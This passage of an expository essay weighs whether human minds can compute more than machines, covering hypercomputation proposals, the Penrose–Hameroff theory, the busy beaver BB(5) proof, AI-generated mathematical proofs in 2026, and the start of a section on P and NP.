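Gödel's theorem does not show that minds exceed machines, but it doesn't show that minds are machines either. The usual reason for thinking that people share the limits of computers comes from physics, and it goes like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and whatever a person says or writes results from physical processes.
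2. For any process that obeys the known laws of physics, a computer with enough time and memory can calculate what will happen to any required accuracy.
3. So some program could receive the same sights and sounds as a person and respond as that person would.
4. No program decides the halting problem, so no person does either.

Most of the doubts are about step 2. Physical theories describe positions and voltages with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while a program stores only finitely many. Rounding would not matter much if small errors stayed small, but brains may be chaotic, so small errors could grow quickly. If an error doubles every tenth of a second, each extra binary digit in the starting data adds only a tenth of a second of accurate simulation, and a simulation of a particular woman would soon say different things from her. But a fly landing on her hand would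 also have changed what she said. Chaos alone does not rule out a program that is as good at mathematics as she is, and the argument does not require the program to reproduce her exact words.

Unknown physics is a more serious worry. Physicists have no complete theory that covers both quantum mechanics and gravity, and the correct theory could include a process that no program can calculate.

Deutsch's version of the physical Church–Turing thesis turns step 2 into a principle of physics. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch 1985) sets out the conditions for one universal machine, working by finite means, to simulate every real system perfectly. A simulation is perfect if every possible measurement would give the same results with the same probabilities as on the original. A machine works by finite means if only a finite part of it moves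 in each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the whole rule for the motion.

Turing's machine fails this strict test in classical physics because even a simple system has a continuum of possible states, while there are only as many programs as whole numbers. So Deutsch designed a universal quantum computer. He argued that it can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with finitely many distinguishable states). Heat helps because every real system exchanges some with its surroundings, which blurs the system's behaviour, and the quantum computer can match the blurred behaviour exactly by choosing at random between several calculations.

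Deutsch left open whether everything in nature is of this kind. He saw no contradiction in a device that computes what no Turing machine can, and pointed out that even addition is possible only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add. Like the conservation of energy, the principle would have to be abandoned if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

### Quantities with infinitely many digits

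Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. One proposal for it relies on the digits that a program rounds off. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, Siegelmann (1995) studied networks of simple processors. Each processor multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and outputs the sum, limited to the range 0 to 1. These networks have the same power as Turing machines if the weights are fractions such as 3/8, but they can compute more if the weights can be any real numbers.

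To see how, let *w* be the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if program number *n* halts and 0 if it runs forever. This number exists, although no program can print all its digits. Suppose a network has *w* as one of its weights. To determine whether program 5 halts, the network doubles *w* four times, dropping any whole part each time, and reads the first binary digit of what remains. The same method works for every program.

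But the network looks up the answer in a table already stored in the weight, rather than working out which programs halt. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), real weights correspond precisely to "advice", extra text that a Turing machine receives along with its input. To set the weight to *w*, an engineer would already have to know which programs halt.

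Nature might instead have set a physical constant whose digits tabulate the answers to undecidable questions. Deutsch considered this possibility and rejected the objection that nobody could ever check the table. He argued that we trust a calculator because we believe the physics behind its design, and that we could come to trust the table in the same way. We could also refute the theory behind the table if we saw a program stop that the table listed as running forever. So the idea makes sense, but nobody has found such a constant.

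Reading the digits is also a problem. As Siegelmann notes, infinite precision is not necessary, because a computation of *q* steps uses at most *q* binary digits, but an ordinary program could store the same *q* digits and do equally well. The network gains an advantage over every program only if the available precision has no limit, and in practice precision runs out quickly. If the weight is the length of a rod in metres, the 34th binary digit corresponds to about half the width of a hydrogen atom, and a rod made of atoms has no definite length at that scale.

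UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's group, suggests that the real number need not be written down explicitly. Any process that a real number affects might compute more than a Turing machine can, including a biological network whose neurons differ slightly. No engineer would then be needed to supply the number, but the tiny differences would still have to influence the result reliably, and brains are noisy.

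### What noise does to an analogue network

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise removes the extra power. In their model, the state of the network is a list of numbers within fixed bounds, and noise moves that state at random after each step. The network only has to give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They found that such a network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape.

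The reason is roughly that noise makes similar states indistinguishable. If two states differ very slightly, the next noisy step could take each to a range of states, and the two ranges are almost the same. No later step can reliably recover the difference. Since the numbers are bounded, only finitely many differences are large enough to survive. The infinitely many digits of *w* are still in the weight, but only the first few can affect the answer.

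Maass and Orponen's proof also covers networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as biological neurons do. The proof divides time into short windows, for example of 30 milliseconds, and describes each neuron by when it fired within the window. Neither unlimited time nor real-valued parameters help these networks. The proof requires the noise to vary smoothly enough, which was true of every concrete case they examined. It also requires bounded states, so it does not cover a person who writes on an ever-growing pile of paper. But paper stores ordinary symbols, so it would only give the person the equivalent of a Turing machine's tape.

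Some common kinds of noise limit analogue networks even further. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that networks with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise cannot do everything that finite automata can. According to *On probabilistic analog automata*, they can recognise only "definite" patterns, which depend on a limited number of the most recent symbols.

Brains are noisy. In *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, Maass and Natschläger call the unreliability of synapses, the junctions between neurons, "well-established", and suggest that it may even be useful for computing. Analogue hypercomputation in the brain would therefore need a quantity that keeps unlimited precision despite the noise, and nobody has found one.

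### Infinitely many steps

Copeland's accelerating machine, which does each step in half the time of the one before, needs matter that can speed up without limit. If a part moves the same distance in each step, its speed doubles every time, so a part that starts at one metre per second would have to exceed the speed of light after 29 doublings. Shrinking the distances would only delay the problem, because the machine would soon need parts smaller than atoms.

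In *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, Syropoulos (2009) takes such proposals seriously and cites John Earman's remark that anyone who walks from A to B crosses infinitely many ever-smaller intervals in a finite time. Unlike the walker, however, the accelerating machine has to perform infinitely many separate operations, each time reading a symbol, writing another and keeping the result.

General relativity offers another way to learn the result of an endless computation in a finite time, because clocks on different paths through spacetime can record different amounts of time. David Malament and Mark Hogarth studied spacetimes in which this difference becomes infinite. In a standard example, a user falls into a rotating black hole while a computer stays outside, runs a program, and sends him a signal if the program stops. After a finite time on his own clock, the user reaches a point at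 which the computer's entire infinite future lies in his past. If no signal has arrived by then, he knows that the program never stops.

The computer would need unlimited memory and would have to run forever. Signals would also reach the user with enormous energies, and physicists doubt that the required region inside a real black hole would survive small disturbances. Even if such a region exists somewhere in the universe, there is none inside a human skull, so this proposal might matter for the physical Church–Turing thesis but not for human thought.

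### Quantum computers

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, call it a misconception that quantum computers enable hypercomputation, which means computing what a Turing machine cannot. A quantum computer works with superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of several states at once. Popular accounts often say that it tries all possible answers simultaneously, which makes it sound as if it could check infinitely many.

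An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping a list of numbers, one for each combination of zeros and ones, and updating the list at every step. For 50 quantum bits the list has about 10^15 entries, and each extra bit doubles it. The simulation may therefore be too slow to be practical, but it can calculate the same probabilities to any accuracy. So a quantum computer can be much faster on some problems, but it cannot solve any that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with enough time and memory. Deutsch showed in 1985 that his model of a quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine.

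Deutsch illustrated the difference with an investor who needs two day-long calculations to choose tomorrow's investments. An ordinary single processor would finish a day too late. In Deutsch's scheme, a quantum computer combines both calculations in one day but succeeds only half the time, and the investor stays out of the market when it fails. This could be very valuable, but the ordinary processor would produce the same answer in two days.

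Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method meant to decide whether any given equation in several unknowns has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no Turing machine can do this for every equation. Kieu imagined a quantum system whose energy measures how far each combination of whole numbers is from solving the equation, so that its lowest energy is zero exactly when a solution exists. The experimenter starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes it into this one. If the change is slow enough, quantum mechanics implies that the system will probably still be in its lowest-energy state at the end, and measuring it reveals the answer.

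The difficulty is knowing how slowly the process must run. If a formula gave a long enough running time for every equation, an ordinary computer should be able to simulate the process for that long and read off the answer, which Matiyasevich's theorem rules out. The experimenter would need some other way to tell when to stop. Warren Smith argued in print that Kieu's method is flawed, and Kieu rejected his arguments. Syropoulos sides with Kieu but grants that it is not yet known how to carry out the individual steps efficiently.

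### Why random choices do not help

Quantum measurements also produce random results. A random process can produce a sequence that no program can print, but that is different from answering an undecidable question. If you toss a fair coin forever, the sequence of heads and tails will almost certainly be uncomputable, because programs can print only a vanishingly small share of all infinite sequences.

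*Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, by de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, showed in 1956 that adding a fair coin to a machine does not let it decide anything new. Suppose, for example, that a machine with such a coin answers every yes-or-no question in some family correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. A machine without a coin can answer the same questions by simulating the first machine on every possible sequence of one toss, then of two tosses, and so on. It adds up the probabilities of the runs that end in "yes" and of those that end in "no". Eventually one total exceeds one half, and that answer is correct.

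The one exception is a coin whose probability of landing heads is itself an uncomputable number, such as *w*. A machine could estimate that number's digits by tossing the coin many times, but this brings back the problem of infinite precision. Learning 30 binary digits would take around a billion billion tosses, and the coin's bias would have to stay exactly the same throughout.

Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, claims that randomness provides hypercomputation. He describes an "Abhi machine", which measures a two-state quantum system at a series of chosen times and writes down 0 or 1 each time. He concludes that the machine can compute any real number, including uncomputable ones, because any sequence of zeros and ones might result.

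This counts the machine as having computed every sequence it might output. By that standard, tossing a coin also computes every sequence. If each measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Abhi machine prints the first 100 digits of *w* correctly about once in 10^30 attempts, and nothing distinguishes that attempt from the others. A person with the machine would be no better at deciding which programs halt than a person without it.

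Muraleedharan also proposes to sort programs by having a person guess how much memory each one needs, then running it within that limit. He argues that the guess is large enough with probability 1, because there are infinitely many larger numbers. His argument assumes that the person is equally likely to name any whole number, and no such probability distribution exists. However people pick numbers, some programs that eventually halt need so much memory that almost every guess would be too small.

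His other arguments have similar problems. One is that there are uncountably many possible environments but only countably many programs, so no robot with a Turing machine for a brain could act correctly in all of them. But a robot has sensors, and even a program that just copies its input can produce uncountably many different outputs from different inputs. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate program for each environment. Another argument is that a Turing machine cannot find out whether its own memory is infinite, whereas the mathematician who defined it knows. But a second Turing machine given the same definition could report this too, so the mathematician's advantage doesn't depend on being human.

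### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose realised that his logical argument needed a physical process that no computer can simulate. He looked for one in the collapse of quantum superpositions, the change from a combination of states to a single definite one. He proposed that gravity causes collapse when the superposed states differ enough in how their mass is distributed. The expected time to collapse is about ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the states. Penrose suggested that the outcome is neither random nor computable.

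The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in the microtubules of neurons, which are hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres across that support the cell and carry materials along it. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions that last until gravity collapses them. These collapses are supposed to affect when neurons fire and to produce moments of consciousness. One version matches the collapses to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which would require the superpositions to last about 25 milliseconds.

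Superpositions break down when their surroundings disturb them, a process called decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition would last about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule and about 10^-20 seconds in a neuron that is both firing and not firing. Relevant brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so the superpositions would end far too soon to influence them.

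Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed a disturbance in two places along the tube at once, whereas their theory involves much smaller differences in the shape of proteins. After correcting for this and for some electrical properties, they got between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. This is up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's figure, but still at least 250 times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water and other shielding around the tubes could make up the difference. This suggestion is much more speculative than their correction to Tegmark's model.

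Some recent experiments support parts of the proposal. In 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit light collectively after absorbing ultraviolet light, a quantum effect called superradiance. The effect occurs at ordinary temperatures but lasts far less time than a neuron takes to fire. Khan and colleagues (2024) injected rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that rights them when they are turned over. This suggests microtubules play some role in anaesthesia, but the effect need not be quantum, since microtubules also have ordinary functions in the cell. Michael Wiest, who worked on the rat study, argued in 2025 that such findings support a quantum theory of consciousness.

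Even clear proof of long-lasting superpositions in neurons would not show that human thought is uncomputable. If the brain used them as a quantum computer does, it might gain speed, but Muraleedharan himself accepts that a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer. If collapse is random, as standard quantum mechanics predicts, it gives the brain a source of randomness. For Penrose to be right, collapse must follow a rule that no program can reproduce, and neurons must use that rule to find mathematical truths. Nobody has stated such a rule, and none of these experiments tested for one.

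### Whether the simulation argument establishes anything

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, attack the simulation argument without appealing to any exotic physics. They describe their view as a strict version of materialism, but hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a human being. In a paper dated October 2026, they conclude that the simulation argument "establishes nothing" against this, for these reasons:

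- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
- The argument assumes that we have the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything around them that affects them.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain. It would not predict what happens in an open and changing environment.

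Landgrebe and Smith's last point depends on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over time for one individual can differ from the average over a group. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth of a large group grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round, because one win and one loss leave her with 90% of what she had. They think that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a far more complicated way, so past data never provide a reliable sample of the future, and a system that learns from such data is not guaranteed to cope with new situations.

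Landgrebe and Smith are right that Deutsch's principle is unproven and that the simulation argument does not tell anyone how to build a mind. But its purpose is to show that a brain computes nothing a Turing machine cannot, and they explicitly do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". Their objection is about whether people can find the right program, which is compatible with the claim that one exists.

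A non-ergodic process can also be computable, since a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. But a person also lives through only one history and cannot predict an open environment, and Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains still respond well to situations nothing has prepared them for. If that ability comes from the brain's physical processes, as materialists think, an exact simulation given the same inputs would have it too.

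The practical problem of finding the program remains. Nobody needs to measure 10^26 particles if a much simpler program can be equally intelligent, just as an aeroplane can fly without copying a bird's muscles. Natural selection also produced intelligent brains without a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that selection worked directly on living matter, while programmers have to work with models. The simulation argument cannot settle whether training can succeed where explicit modelling fails, because that depends on the particular methods used.

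### Finite memory

If a brain can reliably distinguish only finitely many of its own states, it is a finite automaton, and so less powerful than an ideal Turing machine, which has unlimited tape. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that artificial neural networks with whole-number weights are also equivalent to finite automata, as are other networks when the precision of their analogue states is limited.

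This makes a brain on its own strictly weaker than an ideal Turing machine. For example, a short program for a Turing machine can check whether a row of opening brackets, however long, is followed by an equal number of closing ones. A finite automaton has to keep count using a fixed number of states, so if the row is long enough, two different counts put it in the same state and it cannot tell them apart.

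*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* describes a proposed postulate under which a physical system's memory limits what it can compute, even if it can run forever. Pencil and paper add to a person's memory, and a computer adds much more, but both eventually run out of space, unlike a Turing machine's tape.

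## How people and programs have fared on undecidable problems

Some writers argue that people have an ability that programs lack, based on what people do at work rather than on Gödel's theorem or physics. Programmers judge every day whether their code will stop, and mathematicians settle questions about endless searches. These writers point out that no program can do this for every case.

Eric Holloway gives a cautious version in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem*. It is very hard to prove formally that even simple programs stop, he writes, yet programmers routinely write complex programs that depend on stopping. He admits that people cannot settle every case. He also considers the objection that someone could build a program that takes his prediction of whether it will stop and then does the opposite. He replies by imagining an oracle, a device that answers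 every question of some kind, with an infinite table showing which ordinary programs stop. A contrary program with the oracle inside it would still make the oracle's prediction wrong, even though the table is right about every ordinary program. So the contrary program does not show that people lack such a table.

That is correct, but it gives no reason to think that people have the table. Programmers choose what they write, and they mostly write loops whose end is easy to see, such as a countdown from 10 to 0. They also misjudge some loops, which is why software sometimes freezes. When Syropoulos (2004) appealed to the skill of expert programmers in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, he had "simple" programs in mind. A termination prover is software that can judge many such programs too. It looks for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever, like the number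 in the countdown. If it finds one, the loop must end. If it doesn't, it may stop without an answer, as a programmer might.

Winston Ewert makes a bolder argument in *Programmer*, an excerpt from a 2023 book. He calls anything that correctly judges whether some programs halt a partial halting detector, and claims that only a more powerful detector can produce an accurate one. He argues that people use their own detector when they build an AI, so the AI is always weaker than they are, and no AI can build a better AI. He adds that natural selection is too simple to have produced the human detector, and that it must ultimately come from an intelligence that does not compute.

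The premise is false as it stands. A program that runs other programs for a million steps, answers "halts" if they stop, and otherwise answers "don't know" is never wrong. It could easily write a copy of itself that runs them for two million steps, and the copy would settle every case the original settles and some others. Ewert could reply that a person had to write the original and understand why it is accurate, but doubling the limit doesn't require that person's skill.

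### The busy beaver function

In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006), Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues made the argument from practice more exact by using a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The function is defined over all Turing machines that have *n* states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. The busy beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops. Radó also defined Σ(*n*), the largest number of 1s that any of these machines leaves on the tape when it stops.

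For two states there are 6,561 possible sets of rules. One of the winners has two states, A and B. In state A it always writes a 1 and switches to B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B it also writes a 1, but if it read a 0 it moves left and returns to A, and if it read a 1 it moves right and stops. It runs like this:

| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state | 1s on the tape |
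|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | left | B | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | left | A | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | right | B | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | right | stops | 4 |

No two-state machine runs for longer and then stops, so BB(2) is 6. No other leaves more 1s either, so Σ(2) is 4.

A program that computed BB(*n*) for every *n* could be used to solve the halting problem. Given a machine with *n* states, one would compute BB(*n*) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. The same method would cover machines with inputs, because extra states can write the input on the tape first. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*. Nor can a program compute an upper limit on BB(*n*) for every *n*, since running each machine up to that limit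 would also show whether it halts. BB(*n*) therefore eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

Bringsjord and his co-authors started from Gödel's remark that the human mind has a power "converging to infinity". When they wrote, people had found the values of Σ for one to four states. They argued that if people can find the value for *n* states, people can eventually find it for *n* + 1. People could then find every value, which no program can do, so people would hypercompute. Bringsjord and his co-authors called the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

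Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* lists as an open problem how much extra information somebody who knows BB(*n*) would need to compute BB(*n* + 1). Since 2006, people have gone from one value to the next only once, from four-state machines to five-state machines.

### How people and computers found BB(5)

Radó and Shen Lin proved in the 1960s that BB(3) is 21. Radó thought the four-state case was "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady proved in 1983 that BB(4) is 107. Brady's programs could not determine whether some of the machines would stop, so he studied printouts of those machines until he was satisfied that none ever would.

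In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. This proved only that BB(5) is at least that large. To establish that it is exactly that number, somebody still had to prove that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or runs forever. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

The proof came in 2024 from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project that Tristan Stérin had started two years earlier. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the volunteers found the proof. Most had no academic post, and some remain anonymous.

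There are about 16.7 trillion possible sets of rules for a machine with five states. A program reduced these to 181,385,789 machines by starting with no rules and adding one only when a machine needed it, so it did not separately count machines that differ only in rules they never use. It also skipped machines that differ only in the names of their states.

The volunteers then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle certain kinds of machine and leave the rest undecided. The simplest one ran each machine for up to 130 steps to see whether it stopped or began repeating itself, which settled about 97% of them. Most of the others needed a more general method. Suppose a machine stops only if it reads a 0 in state E. A decider using this method looks for a property that the starting tape has, that every step preserves, and that rules out reading a 0 in state E. Finding one proves that the machine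 runs forever.

Forty machines needed individual certificates, which are hard to find but easy for a program to check. The volunteers built some by hand and found others by brute force, sometimes after weeks of computing. The brute-force searches count against Ewert's premise too, because blind trial and error and a simple check settled machines that nobody had managed to settle any other way.

No decider could settle the last 13 machines, so people had to work out what each one was doing. One of them, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat. It is named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose program left 43 five-state machines unsettled in 2003. Another, Skelet #17, stores a list of numbers on its tape and stops only if the list takes a certain form. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that the list never takes that form.

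Finally, a contributor known as mxdys combined this work with new deciders in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq verified that the deciders never give a wrong answer, then ran them on all the machines. It found that 48,379,894 machines stop within 47,176,870 steps and the other 133,005,895 run forever. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The contributors did not use AI code completion for the Coq proof.

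### Six states and more

Nobody knows the value of BB(6). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the lower bound established in 2022 already had more digits than there are atoms in the universe. In June 2025 mxdys raised it twice within nine days. The first new bound is a tower of powers (10^10^10 and so on) about 11 million tens high. The second is a tower whose height is also a tower of tens, and the height of that tower is a tower of about eight tens.

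According to the bbchallenge wiki page *BB(6)*, mxdys's list of unsettled six-state machines was down to 608 by 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Contributors had settled 11 machines previously on the list just by running an existing program with larger limits. Ewert says no program could make this kind of improvement to itself.

Antihydra is one of the machines still unsettled. Whether it stops depends on a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If a number *x* is even, the next is 3*x*/2, and if *x* is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

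This almost certainly never happens. If odd and even numbers come up about equally often, like heads and tails, the count of odd numbers falls further and further short of twice the count of even ones, and soon has practically no chance of catching up. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever stops at about 10^-224,394,395. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody knows how to prove that it never has a long enough run of odd numbers. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *x* with 3*x* + 1. To find BB(6), somebody has to determine whether Antihydra and about a dozen similar machines ever stop. For one of these, the estimated chance of stopping is about two in five, so people can't confidently guess whether it does.

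Some larger machines encode famous problems. For example, the Goldbach program can be written with 25 states, so anyone who proves the value of BB(25) will in effect have settled the Goldbach conjecture.

Once machines have enough states, the standard axioms of set theory can no longer settle whether each of them halts. For example, a machine can list everything that follows from these axioms and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem they cannot prove that it does. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine of this kind with 748 states, and smaller ones with 636 and 432 states that were still awaiting verification in 2025. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports one with 372 states for the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic. Aaronson conjectures that set theory cannot prove even the value of BB(20).

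### What people have shown so far

The record does not support Bringsjord's step from *n* to *n* + 1. The step from four states to five took 41 years, and the step to six requires solving problems that nobody knows how to approach. After 748 states at the latest, people would need new axioms, and they would have to keep finding acceptable ones forever as the machines grew. This is possible, but it amounts to Gödel's first alternative, that no algorithm captures the mathematical mind. Bringsjord therefore assumes something very close to his conclusion.

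A program could also have achieved the successes so far. The value of BB(5) has a formal Coq proof, and a program that listed every possible Coq proof in order of length would eventually reach it. That would take absurdly long. People were more efficient because they had good ideas about where to look, and once somebody had turned an idea into a decider, a computer could apply it to millions of machines.

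People and programs also get stuck on the same problems. People can calculate probabilities and so know, in some sense, that Antihydra never stops, but a program can do the same calculation. Even the guessing program from the discussion of Lucas, which answers "runs forever" until a machine stops, gives the same answer.

### AI proofs in 2026

AI has become much more useful for this work since the BB(5) proof. According to bbchallenge, AI played a larger part in settling the six-state machines, especially the last thousand or so, including by producing solutions and formal proofs automatically.

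AI systems have also started to solve open problems in other parts of mathematics. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, has in some cases solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours without human help, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1940s conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

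In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten have complete proofs in Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent this much on without solving them.

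On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

How much these manuscripts prove depends on who or what has checked them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

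The remaining results still lack independent verification. They may include some of the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, which mathematicians had not confirmed when IBTimes Australia published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that this was not an endorsement of the proofs. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

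A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, since nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But Lean checks only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the problem they care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), though Hansen still thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. Most experts cannot yet check OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that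 the proof is correct before releasing it.

Even if we count only results with a Lean proof, programs have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a decade or more. Scientific American credits Astra, the model behind the August proofs, with superhuman patience rather than a profound intellectual leap in one of its results, where the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. That may be fair, but Ewert and Bringsjord's argument depends on people solving problems in a way that no program can, and each problem a program solves through patience leaves them one fewer example.

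### Whether people still have a field of their own

It is now hard to name a class of problems that people can solve and programs cannot. A good test would use problems that AI systems failed to solve and people later solved. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish its model's failures, which the company says number in the thousands. Nobody can run the test without that list.

Choosing new axioms may be the best remaining candidate for an ability in which people surpass all programs, since a program that only draws consequences from fixed axioms never adds to them. Mathematicians do propose new axioms for set theory, and they judge them partly by whether the consequences seem right. But they often disagree about the result, and a program could also adopt axioms on trial, like the guessing machine that Hempel and Rogers suggested. To prove that people surpass all programs here, one would have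 to show that people keep choosing true axioms without end.

No finite record of correct answers could show that a person had done something uncomputable. As in Maudlin's argument against Penrose, some program could print the whole record, and it would usually need to store far less than all the answers. For example, the BB(5) proof covers 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 stop. Someone who knew only how many stop could write a short program that runs all the machines side by side, waits until that many have stopped, and correctly reports that the rest run forever. For a billion much harder machines, the program would need to store a number of at most ten digits. It might take unimaginably long to finish, but it would still be an ordinary program.

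Watching the person more closely would not settle the matter either. In an online discussion that Syropoulos quotes, Timothy Chow imagined somebody handing him a machine that solves the halting problem. If the machine, or a person with the same ability, answers "halts", we can in principle confirm it by waiting for the program to halt. If the answer is "runs forever", we need a proof. A program that lists all proofs from the axioms we accept would eventually find any proof we could give from them, and if no proof exists, we cannot confirm the answer.

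Human failures don't refute the claim that minds can solve problems that no computer can, because a mind with this power might still lack the time or attention to solve Antihydra. Deutsch thought we could come to trust a table of uncomputable answers if we had a well-tested physical theory of where it came from. A claim that people have this power would need similar support, and neither Ewert nor Bringsjord has a tested theory of how a brain could get the answers.

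## Problems that are solvable in principle but take too long

The halting problem rarely affects people in practice, because few need a method that works on every possible program. Many more need to plan a delivery route, a hospital rota or a factory schedule. A computer could in principle solve these problems by checking every option, since the number of options is finite. But there may be so many that checking them all would take trillions of years.

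The standard example is the travelling salesman problem. Given the distances between some cities, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. That makes 12 tours for 5 cities, 181,440 for 10, and about 6 × 10^16 for 20. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, calculate that a program checking 1,000 tours per second would need about 1.9 million years to check them all for 20 cities.

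Having many options does not by itself make a problem hard. There are astronomically many routes between two addresses in a large city, but a satnav finds the shortest one almost immediately. Once it has found the shortest way to a junction, it can discard every longer way of getting there. Nobody has found a shortcut this good for the travelling salesman problem.

### P, NP and NP-complete problems

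Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*^2 or *n*^3. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast method can answer. One example is whether there is a route shorter than 10 kilometres between two addresses.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. We can turn the travelling salesman problem into such a question by asking whether there is a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres. Given such a tour, a computer can confirm the "yes" by adding up the distances. A "no" is harder to confirm, because it means that every tour is too long. Every question in P is also in NP, since a computer can check an answer by working it out again.

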